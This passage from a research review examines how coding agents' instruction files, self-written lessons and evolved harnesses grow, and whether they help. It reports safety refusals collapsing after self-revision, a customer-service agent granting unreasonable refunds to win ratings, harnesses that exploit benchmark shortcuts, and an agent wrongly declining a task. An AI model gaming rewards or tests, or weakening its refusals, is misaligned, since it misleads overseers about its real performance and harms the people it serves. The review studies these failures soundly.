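Some fixes also caused trouble. A guard against destructive commands blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted one of those commands. A timer that kept copies of the repository in sync interrupted agents while they were working. According to its log, it set aside unsaved changes 197 times. This sometimes caused conflicts between files, so he added another check to prevent those conflicts.

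Following the length of a single file can be misleading. AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. After a check was added to cap its length, it ended the study at 1,435 words, but many of the rules had moved into skills and into rule files for particular folders.

| Day of the study | What happened | Total rule text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AGENTS.md introduced | 4,921 words |
| 14 | Cap on AGENTS.md | Still growing |
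| 18 | Peak | 17,366 words |
| 20 | Rules merged and shortened by hand | 11,877 words |
| 41 | End of the study | 15,122 words |

The system's total rule text tripled over the six weeks. It grew by about 690 words a day before the peak. The cleanup on day 20 cut it by 32%, and it then grew by about 155 words a day. Growth may have slowed because the system was no longer new. AGENTS.md alone shrank by 60% after the peak, so counting only that file would have missed the overall growth.

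Chakrabarti found very little text moving between files, and the total text in the instruction files he studied rose by 140%. However, his study doesn't cover skills, so a project that moves its rules into skills, as vendors recommend, could appear to be deleting them.

### Replaying old failures

In the most informative part of the case study, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether old fixes still made a difference. He chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. He then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times in each copy.

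| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving an outdated count of skills in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a banned type of dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running a command that wiped unsaved notes | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
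| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

In three of the four tasks that the agent completed, the old failure didn't happen even without the fix. But only the reversed-decision task tested whether a written rule had become unnecessary. In the cover-letter task, both copies included a written ban on the dash, so the task tested only the additional check. In the fourth task, the agent never tried the dangerous command, but a safeguard may still be worth keeping for the rare occasion when it does.

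The fifth task didn't show whether the rule being tested was useful, because another rule in the repository told agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. The agent read the real date from the computer's clock, concluded that the deadlines in the old copy of the repository were imminent, and refused the task.

The need for a fix may depend on the model. The older models, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, used the banned dash in two of 12 cover letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in none of 12. The rule about time estimates seems not to have helped Sonnet 4.5, which did need it. The model overestimated in two of three runs without the rule and in two of three with it.

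These samples are tiny. A failure that happens in 30% of runs has about a 34% chance of not appearing in three runs. Even the clearest result, three failures out of three without the fix against none out of two with it, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the fix did nothing. The original failures happened with Claude Opus models and in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, while the main replays used Sonnet. A failure may have disappeared because the model was different or because the recreated task left out whatever had triggered it, rather than because models had improved. He also designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and chose which failures to replay.

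The method is more valuable than the individual results. All 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a maintainer could afford many more runs of a test like this whenever a new model comes out, at least for failures with a clear trigger. Asking a model to find out-of-date documentation is less reliable. In nine audits of the same repository by three Claude models, the best model found about half of the 47 known stale statements per audit, and every audit missed the same 12. The audits rarely flagged statements that were still accurate, so a maintainer could use them to list candidates for removal.

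### Who made the edits

These studies are evidence about self-revision only to the extent that agents, or people who rely on agents, made the changes. Chakrabarti's hazard estimates combine edits by people and by agents. Of 11 rewrites he selected for a later experiment, six showed no sign of a coding agent, so people may have done some of the rewriting themselves.

Zarzycki's census of 22,854 popular repositories has the broadest figures on authorship. Some coding agents add a signature to the commits they help with. Among 106,279 commits that changed AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files, 24.5% had such a signature, and 17.7% of projects with these files had created them in a signed commit. The true shares of agent-assisted work must be higher. *Hidden in Plain Sight* found that Anthropic's built-in instructions tell Claude Code to sign its commits, but found no such instruction in three other agents.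 Some projects also forbid the signature.

A signature also doesn't show who thought of the change. An agent may save a line that a developer dictated, or draft one that the developer then saves. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 72% of 99 developers said they have AI generate rules and then refine them. Shanto and colleagues studied changes that agents had proposed, but people could revise the proposals before accepting them. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, one person approved the rule changes, whoever wrote them.

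As a result, these histories don't yet show whether agents accumulate instructions faster than people do or delete them more readily. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) could support a first comparison, since it records whether an agent co-signed the creation of each instruction file and how many later changes an agent co-signed. The comparison would work best in projects that consistently require these signatures, because an unsigned edit there is more likely to be a person's own.

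## Whether accumulated procedures lower performance

To test whether instruction files lower performance, researchers have given coding agents the same tasks with and without a file. Their results seem to conflict. Some found that the files raised costs without helping, while others found that they saved time or increased the number of solved tasks. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured, and some of it is probably noise.

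### Solved tasks, time and money

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 438 Python tasks. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open model. Three hundred tasks came from well-known projects without instruction files, and 138 came from 12 lesser-known projects with instruction files written by their developers. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed every test.

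Agent-generated files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 percentage points on the second. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The average cost of a task rose by 20% and 23% with generated files and by about 19% with the developers' files.

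The agents acted on what the files said. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. Many files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help the agents reach the relevant code any sooner.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, got a more favourable result with Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects. With an AGENTS.md file, the median task took 70 seconds instead of 99, and median output tokens fell by 17%. Median total tokens barely changed, because output was only about 1% of the total and the rest was text the agent read. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt.

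The two studies are largely compatible, because an agent can finish sooner without costing less or solving more. Their results do differ on how much work the agent did. In the first, GPT-5.2 did about 20% more reasoning with the developers' files, while in the second a closely related model wrote less. The choice of files and tasks may explain the difference. Lulla and colleagues kept only files that described a project's purpose, structure and conventions, and only code changes of up to 100 lines.

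In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) describes a project whose context file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. In another project, where there was little to warn about, the agent was slightly slower with the file. The comparison covers only five tasks and Khatri hadn't planned it, but it is plausible that a line saves time if it tells the agent something that would take a long time to find out.

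Khatri's main experiment, on 17 tasks, found no clear effect on correctness. Claude Code solved 53% of the tasks without the project's file and 56% with it, while Codex solved 59% without it and 57% with it. A test of that size would miss even a true 30-point effect about four times in ten, so this result rules out very little. Khatri's inspection of the near misses is more informative. They came from errors of design and skill rather than missing facts about the project, and adding the file never turned one into a success. In one near miss, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure.

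Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagree because each used a different agent, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or impossible for another. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex as well as Claude Code. A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different things, since Lulla and colleagues didn't measure correctness.

### Whether it matters what the rules say

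Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, report a much larger benefit. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, chosen because the agent had solved each once or twice in three earlier attempts. It solved 50.0% with no rules and 63.8% with a hand-picked set of good practices, but it did just as well with three rule files drawn at random from GitHub. Rules meant for a different kind of programming did slightly better (58.6%) than rules for the right kind (56.9%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that any instructions about coding make the model work more carefully.

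One unlucky baseline run could explain this result, because all seven sets of rules were compared with the same run, which scored 50.0%. All seven beat that score, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each had an independent, even chance of doing so, but comparisons that share a baseline aren't independent. In the next experiment, the agent averaged 60.3% over three runs without rules, and only two of the seven sets beat that figure.

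The next experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50. The average score stayed between 59% and 67%, and it was 66.7% with 50 rules. This is fairly direct evidence that adding rules does not by itself make an agent worse, although many of the files Chakrabarti studied had more than 50 rules.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a set of 18 rules on 35 tasks, removing one rule at a time. Removing any of three rules lowered the score by more than five points, and all three were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Removing any of four others raised the score by more than five points, and all four told the agent to do something, such as follow the existing code style. The other 11 made little difference. The ban on refactoring had the largest effect, at 20 points, and was the only rule whose effect was individually significant. The contrast between prohibitions and other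 rules disappears if the threshold is ten points instead of five.

In another test, the agent retried 17 tasks it had solved before, using one of 18 rules at a time. It failed at least two tasks with 14 of the rules, and four tasks with three of them. But it also failed about 12% of the tasks when it retried them without rules. At that rate, chance alone would lead to at least two failures with about 11 rules, and at least four failures with two or three. One of the three worst rules was a ban on installing new software packages, which had looked helpful when the team removed rules from the full set. The evidence that prohibitions work better than other rules is therefore weak.

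This is a problem for maintainers who want to prune a file by testing each line. On tasks like these, two runs with different rules produce different results at least a quarter of the time, mostly by chance. If the results differ on 30% of tasks, a maintainer would need over 900 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. It is more practical to test removing a whole group of lines, because their combined effect may be large enough to detect.

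### Following many instructions at once

An agent might solve as many tasks as before while following each instruction less reliably. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The instruction file told the agent to start every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. The comment never appeared without the file, so its presence showed that the agent had followed the instruction.

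| Length of file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

The differences were not significant. Moving the instruction from the top of the file to the bottom lowered compliance from 68% to 62%, which was not significant either. Adding a second file that banned comments inside functions barely changed compliance (64.1% with the ban and 63.7% without). The kind of work mattered more, as the agent added the comment to 71% of functions when building a new page but 45% when reworking an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function in a session, though the decline was uneven.

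Models do much worse on tests that put many requirements on a single answer. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 requirements per answer and checked each requirement with a program. With seven requirements, even the strongest model met them all less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three requirements or fewer.

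These results don't contradict McMillan's, because most of the lines McMillan added had no bearing on the comment. A 500-line file may contain only five instructions that apply to a given function. The model performs worse as more instructions apply at the same time, but a file can grow for a long time without raising that number much.

When many instructions do apply, small failure rates compound. If a model follows each instruction with probability $p$, independently of the others, it follows all $n$ with probability $p^n$.

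| Instructions that apply | 90% reliable on each | 95% reliable | 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 7 | 48% | 70% | 93% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 80 | about 0% | 2% | 45% |

The review *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test that gave five models 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost no answers from any of the models followed every rule. A model that followed 95% of the rules would do almost as badly, so this doesn't mean the models were ignoring most of them.

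However, instructions interfere with one another. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), models given one instruction followed it about 96% of the time. With twenty instructions, the rate fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet, 43% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5-mini. The decline may not start right away for strong models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which the best models' performance held steady as the number of required keywords grew, then dropped more sharply past some point. A maintainer whose file is still below that point would get little warning of the drop.

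### Rules that tests of correctness miss

Developers write many rules for reasons other than passing tests. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents had to extend programs whose existing code all followed one convention, such as a way of writing ID numbers, while the developer wanted another. The agents adopted the new convention in 59 of 60 trials when they had a written rule, and never without any guidance. Nearly every run passed the hidden tests, so the rule would have seemed useless if only solved tasks had been counted.

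Rules can also do harm that doesn't show up in correctness scores. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that a public set of rules left the share of solved tasks at about 50% but lengthened the average solution from 32.5 lines to 44.9. A set that an automated loop had selected by testing also left the score unchanged, but shortened solutions to 24.3 lines. Longer code gives people and agents more to read later, so rules that seem harmless on each task could slow a project over time.

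One rule occasionally does a lot of damage. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) ran four agents on small projects and found that they passed 98.2% of hidden tests without a rules file and 90.9% with one. Nearly all the loss came from Codex, which dropped from 99.0% to 67.7%. The file required agents to do exactly what the task asked and also to add idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a system from processing the same request twice. On these tasks the two rules conflicted. The other three agents gave priority to the task and lost almost nothing. McMillan's contradictory instruction did no comparable damage, probably because it concerned a comment that didn't affect whether the code worked.

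### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Agents that write their own lessons can repeat the same mistake many times. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) used randomized experiments to identify which blocks of self-written lessons harmed an agent's performance. In each of the four settings with harmful blocks, the harm came from one family of rules that sounded useful.

In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, the harmful rules required the agent to submit an answer at the end of every task, even when the task didn't call for one. The model that wrote the rules received only a pass or fail result for each attempt, so it guessed what the checker required. When it also received information about which tests had failed, it wrote no such rules. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the harmful rules made the agent recheck products or give up on them, so it bought less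 often.

With two of the three models tested, most of the harmful lessons were tagged as helpful. Systems like ACE could have the same problem, because their counts of help and harm are useful only if the model can tell which lesson was responsible for a result.

Some reports are more positive. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) found that none of the errors covered by new rules recurred in 11 later sessions. But an error that normally occurs in one session out of ten would have a 31% chance of not occurring in 11 sessions even without a rule.

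Self-revision can also damage abilities that the agent already had. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, call this capability erosion. Let $R_t$ be the state of whatever the agent revises after stage $t$, and $L_{<t}$ its average loss, or error, on the kinds of task it met earlier. Erosion occurs when

$$L_{<t}(R_t) > L_{<t}(R_{t-1}).$$

Yu and colleagues tested revisions to an agent's workflow, skills, model weights and memory. In each case, the agent adapted to one kind of task and then to another, and they retested it on the first. They compared ordinary revision with a version that also penalized changes to whatever had supported earlier successes.

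| What the agent revised | Earlier tasks | Score after ordinary revision | Score after protective revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer-service requests | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills (GPT-5 nano) | Algebra | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Weights (Qwen3-0.6B) | Anatomy questions | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Memory (average of six settings) | Three areas of mathematics | 81.6% | 83.3% |

Both versions had been through revision, so these gaps don't measure how much the agent lost. The memory experiment also includes a starting score, 83.9%, and ordinary revision lowered it by 2.3 points. Each of the six settings used 200 problems, so noise could explain much of a loss that small. The workflow gap is larger but comes to only eight of 68 tasks.

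The workflow result still illustrates the kind of accumulation that worries people who expect ossification. To fix failures on complex requests, the system kept adding checks. Those checks rejected valid but slightly unusual actions, or ended conversations that the agent could have rescued. The protective version also did better on complex requests (33.4% against 23.9%), so the extra checks were not a necessary tradeoff for handling harder requests.

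The losses in the skills experiment came from deleting skills too readily rather than too rarely. The agent could keep only 30 skills and dropped the least-used ones to make room for new ones, so older skills disappeared when the tasks changed. A maintainer who caps the size of a file risks the same problem, especially with instructions for rare situations.

### Safety can decline while scores rise

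An automated loop can also damage something it never measures. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of agents that had revised themselves to do better at ordinary work. They call an unintended change for the worse "misevolution". Two of their experiments compared how agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after revision.

| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Harmful request succeeded, before | Harmful request succeeded, after |
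|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, after three rounds of coding tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, after 20 rounds of optimization | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow looked harmless. It had the model make three attempts and then combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

The memory experiment compared an agent that had no stored lessons with one that had coding strategies in its prompt, so it can't show whether those particular lessons weakened refusals or any long block of coding advice would have. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, which suggests that it had been giving the lessons too much authority.

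In a simulated customer-service job, the agent's performance declined suddenly. It behaved steadily until about the sixtieth round. By then it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The agent had correctly learned what customers liked, but the company wouldn't have wanted it to learn this.

Shao and colleagues also had agents write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of the attempts on the second task were unsafe. This doesn't show that reuse lowered safety, since the agents might have done no better by writing a new tool each time. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more reliably. But whatever the model, a loop that keeps changes because they raise a coding score has no safeguard against becoming less safe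 unless it also tests for safety.

### When there is more to follow than anyone can carry out

Governments run into a similar limit. The political scientists Xavier Fernández-i-Marín, Christoph Knill, Christina Steinbacher and Yves Steinebach compared the social and environmental policies of 21 OECD countries with their administrations' capacity to implement them, over more than forty years. They found that democracies tend to produce more policies than they can implement. The gap was smaller where policymakers took part in implementation and where the implementing agencies could easily pass their concerns back to policymakers.

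Suppose an agency can carry out 1,000 inspections a year and each environmental law requires 200. It can enforce five laws fully. If parliament passes five more and the agency hires no more inspectors, it has to skip half of the required inspections. Reviewing the laws one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, since every law may be sensible. Such a shortfall shows that an administration is overloaded, but not how much worse the air or water becomes.

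An agent is overloaded in much the same way when too many instructions apply to one piece of work. Its overload is easier to fix, because a developer can divide the work among several agents or load instructions only when they are relevant, while agencies usually have to wait for a budget. But the policy study also points to a weakness in how people maintain instruction files. An agent that has to follow forty rules normally has no way to report that they interfere with each other, unless someone asks it or reads through its work.

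The same instruction file can be harmless for one task and lower performance on another. A maintainer can check its effect by removing a batch of instructions and rerunning the agent on the same tasks.

| Effect of accumulation | When to expect it | What happens when the batch is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Few of the instructions apply at once, and they call for little extra work | Neither results nor cost change much |
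| Costly | The agent follows the instructions, but the extra testing and reading rarely change the outcome | Cost falls and results stay the same |
| Damaging | Many instructions apply at once, some conflict with the task, or the agent drew the wrong lesson from its failures | Results improve, sometimes only on older tasks or safety tests |

Most of the experiments on real instruction files fall in the first two rows. But they mainly compared a whole file with no file, so useful lines may have hidden the harm from bad ones. The files were also at most about a year old. The ossification claim is about the oldest lines in a file, and nobody has yet tested those separately on a large scale.

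## Whether the gains from self-revision hold on new tasks

Most instruction files grow without anyone testing the edits. Harness evolution tests them and keeps whichever harness has scored best. Its score therefore almost has to rise, but a higher score doesn't always mean better procedures.

Suppose an accounts office rewrites its fraud checks and then catches more of last year's forged invoices. The only reason might be that three clerks now read each invoice, or that the new checks list last year's forgers by name. A fair test of self-revision therefore needs held-out tasks and the same resources before and after the revision.

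Luck also inflates the winning score when a loop picks the best of many candidates. If ten equally good harnesses are each scored with a random error of about two points, the highest score will be about three points too high.

### Extra attempts against edited harnesses

Wang and colleagues tested whether harness evolution does better than simply making more attempts. They ran each method on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with a budget of five attempts per task. Every method started from the same harness, which had little more than a command-line tool.

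Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one. Sequential refinement makes five in a row, each starting from a summary of the last. Harness evolution runs all the tasks, edits their shared harness, and repeats. The harness evolution system was AHE, which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Harness scaling also edits the harness, but separately for each task.

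In one version of the experiment, the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, it could use the benchmark's tests, both as feedback and to pick a successful attempt.

| Method | Score without the tests | Score with the tests | Solved at least once in five attempts, with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
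| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Comparing 69.7% with 82.0% is a little unfair, because parallel sampling passes a task if any of five attempts succeeds, while the evolved harness is scored on a single attempt. If any success in five counts for both, the gap is only three points. But harness evolution is still behind, and without the tests it did slightly worse than the original harness. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, so a strong model can damage its own harness when it relies only on its own judgment.

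The original and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2% on the 34 held-out tasks. With the evolved harness, Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. This is the most important test because the obvious argument for harness evolution is that a better harness can be reused. A good edit keeps helping without further search, while extra attempts cost money on every task.

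Those changes amount to about one attempt in 68 for each model. If two attempts at the same task give different results a quarter of the time, the margin of error on the overall average is about seven points either way. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large general gain, but it could easily have missed a gain of three or four points. Wang and colleagues also ran a shorter search than Lin and colleagues, with five rounds instead of ten and one attempt per task instead of at least two. Wang and colleagues switched off the part of AHE that looks for ideas in outside harnesses, so that any gain had to come from feedback.

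### Where editing the harness did help

Wang and colleagues got a very different result on games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. The researchers compared sequential refinement, which kept the harness fixed, with harness scaling, which let the agent edit its harness as it played. Both started from a version of VISTA, a harness designed for these games, and had 2,000 actions.

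| What the agent could edit | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, skills, tools and scripts | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Full editing raised scores by about 80%. With Opus 4.8, it raised scores on 19 of the 25 games and lowered them on four. GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100. The agents wrote themselves useful tools, including one that shows what changed between two frames.

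The gains were smaller on EdgeBench, where the agents had 12 hours for each of five long games, such as NetHack and a theme-park simulator. These runs started from Claude Code and Codex, which are already highly engineered. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall. It raised the score in four of the five games with Opus 4.8 and in three with GPT-5.4.

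Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons for the contrast. First, a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, so the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning, while the games left more room for improvement. Second, the games were unfamiliar. A model has seen a lot of command-line work in training, but it has to find out what a new game's symbols do, and it can save what it learns in a note or tool for the next level. Third, a game shows the effect of each action, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped, while a failed programming task may show only that the final result was wrong.

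The results partly fit this explanation. On Terminal-Bench, harness scaling beat sequential refinement by 2.5 points without the tests but lost by 1.4 points with them. It was clearly ahead on both sets of games. But the starting harnesses and the timing of the edits also differed, so the experiments don't isolate the role of feedback or unfamiliarity.

The agents were also adapting to the game on which they were scored. This was legitimate, since learning the game was the task, but it is closer to a factory getting better at making one product than to a general improvement. For the gains to compound, tools from one game would have to help with the next, which this experiment didn't test.

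### Dividing a gain into its sources

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a way to estimate how much of a gain comes from extra computation and how much from learning the test. They compare the original harness, which scores $a$, and the evolved harness, which scores $d$, with an altered version of each. The original harness scores $b$ when it gets as much computation as the evolved one uses, and the evolved harness scores $c$ without its benchmark-specific shortcuts. The three parts of the gain are

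$$T = b - a, \qquad O = d - c, \qquad G = c - b.$$

$T$ is the part due to test-time scaling, $O$ is the part due to overfitting, and $G$ is whatever remains.

Suppose the original harness scores 40, or 52 with extra computation, and the evolved harness scores 70, or 58 without its shortcuts. Of the 30-point gain, 12 points come from extra computation (52 − 40), 12 come from overfitting (70 − 58), and the remaining 6 might be a real improvement.

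An AI agent searches the harness for shortcuts, and a person reviews what it finds. They will miss some shortcuts, so Ding and colleagues treat $O$ as a lower bound and $G$ as an upper bound. This assumes that removing a shortcut leaves everything useful in place. If one rule combines good advice with a guess about the benchmark, deleting the whole rule will make the overfitting look larger than it is.

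They applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system, and 21 had statistically significant gains on the search set. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and scaling for 14%. Overfitting and scaling together made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 cases. The averages for each benchmark show that the result depends on the tasks.

| Benchmark | Cases | Overfitting | Scaling | Remainder |
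|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Thirteen of the 21 cases come from the first two benchmarks, so a different mix could have produced a very different overall average.

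ALFWorld is a text game with chores such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a table. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 revised the harness of a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, with a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and a fixed procedure for each chore. The final harness never called the model. It solved every game in the search set, while the original harness had solved none.

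SWE-bench Verified has fewer such shortcuts, because its tasks come from varied, real projects. One evolved harness notified the agent when an editing command hadn't changed anything, which would be useful in almost any programming job. It also warned against changes that added 12 or more lines, because most fixes in the search tasks were short. Disabling that warning removed 23% of the gain.

A large remainder on the search set doesn't guarantee a gain on other tasks. Ding and colleagues found no overfitting or scaling for two of the models on SWE-bench, yet the evolved harness for each did worse than the original on 50 held-out tasks. Those models had gained only four and six tasks out of 48 during the search, so their harnesses may have been selected partly by luck.

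Most of the models that did the tasks were small, and a much stronger model proposed the edits. In the three cases closest to self-revision by a leading model, Opus 4.8 used AHE to revise its own harness. All of its gain on LiveMath was overfitting, three quarters of its gain on CREATE came from extra computation, and it gained nothing on SWE-bench.

### When new tasks share an old shortcut

Held-out tasks, the usual safeguard against overfitting, can miss it when they are too similar to the search set. The harness that never called its model solved 93.3% of new ALFWorld games. These games included a room and several types of chore missing from the search set, but the harness succeeded because all ALFWorld games share the same rules and vocabulary. In a sense the program does solve ALFWorld, but it would be useless if the appliances had different names.

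LiveMath has a simpler flaw. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option says that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option is the right answer all 21 times, so an agent that always chose it would score 60% without doing any mathematics. All three evolution systems that Ding and colleagues tested found this pattern. One wrote it into code, another into a skill and the third into a prompt. The option is also the right answer in all 53 held-out questions where it appears. Using one evolved harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the other 71 held-out questions.

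*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks without changing the tasks. On 21 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, the researchers reformatted the problem descriptions and reordered the fields in the tools' output. The gain from an existing method, HarnessEvolve, dropped from 8.6 points to 3.8. This drop is only five successes in 105 attempts, so it is weak evidence by itself.

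Their synthetic accounting benchmark, which has known shortcuts built in, gives a clearer result. Removing the shortcuts cut HarnessEvolve's gain on 208 tasks from 11.7 points to 3.0. Zhu and colleagues also built CHASE, in which one agent looks for format changes that destroy the gain and the search then favours edits that survive them. CHASE gained 23.1 points on the version without shortcuts. So the way a loop chooses its edits can make a large difference to how well their gains hold, at least on a benchmark designed to contain shortcuts.

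### Which parts of a harness carry the gains

In its original test, AHE raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Each proposed edit includes a prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it might break, and the system reverses edits that don't work. But Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for edits and to score the results, and they reported the best harness from the run, so some of the 7.3-point gain probably came from fitting those tasks and from luck.

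They then put one evolved part at a time into the original harness. Memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3. Middleware, the code that runs between the model's steps, added 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3. This suggests that self-revision works better when it gives the agent new abilities or specific lessons than when it writes general instructions. With only 89 tasks, though, a two-point difference is about two tasks.

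The three positive gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full harness gained. Several parts made the agent recheck its work before finishing, and the repeated checks used up time on long tasks. On the hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%. An edit that helps by itself can therefore be wasteful or harmful when combined with others, which limits how far gains can accumulate.

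AHE's proposer correctly predicted about half of the tasks that its edits fixed but only 11% of the tasks that they broke, which helps explain why such harm isn't caught.

When Lin and colleagues moved the evolved harness to SWE-bench Verified without further changes, the score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, a gain of two tasks out of 500. But the agent used 12% fewer tokens, so some of the changes evolved on the earlier tasks also saved work on the new ones. ACE's list of lessons, evolved on the same command-line tasks as the harness, lowered the SWE-bench score slightly and used 29% more tokens than the original harness. In ACE's own experiments, the new tasks on which it succeeded were much like the ones it had learned from.

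The evolved AHE harness also helped other models, by up to 10.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the edits weren't just fixes for one model's quirks. But the harness may still be overfitted to the tasks, because these models attempted the same 89 tasks that had guided the search.

### Newer methods with separate test tasks

Several later systems search on one set of tasks and report results on another. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) forbids edits that mention particular tasks, tests or parts of the code being repaired. *DarwinX* (2026) evolves a harness on one set of command-line tasks and freezes it before testing. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of edits per round, rejects benchmark-specific edits and removes parts that stop producing gains. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), one model does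 tasks from five benchmarks and edits the harness it runs on.

| Study | Searched on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessCompass | 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks | The other 450 | 51.6% to 60.4% |
| DarwinX | 94 command-line tasks | 41 others | Three more tasks solved |
| Xia and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified | Up 1.8 points |
| Xu (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Five benchmarks | New tasks from those five | Up 5.0 points on average |
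| Xu (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Five benchmarks | Five different benchmarks | Up 12.5 points on average |

HarnessCompass provides the best evidence against the claim that edits only fit the search tasks. Its 8.8-point gain is about 40 extra tasks out of 450, too many to attribute to luck. On the same split, AHE reached 54.7%. The ban on specific edits accounted for most of the gain, raising the held-out score to 58.4% by itself. When the team then had the agent report its own difficulties with the harness, the search score rose further but the held-out score fell to 55.8%. The held-out score recovered only after the team developed code and written guidance separately and merged the useful edits.

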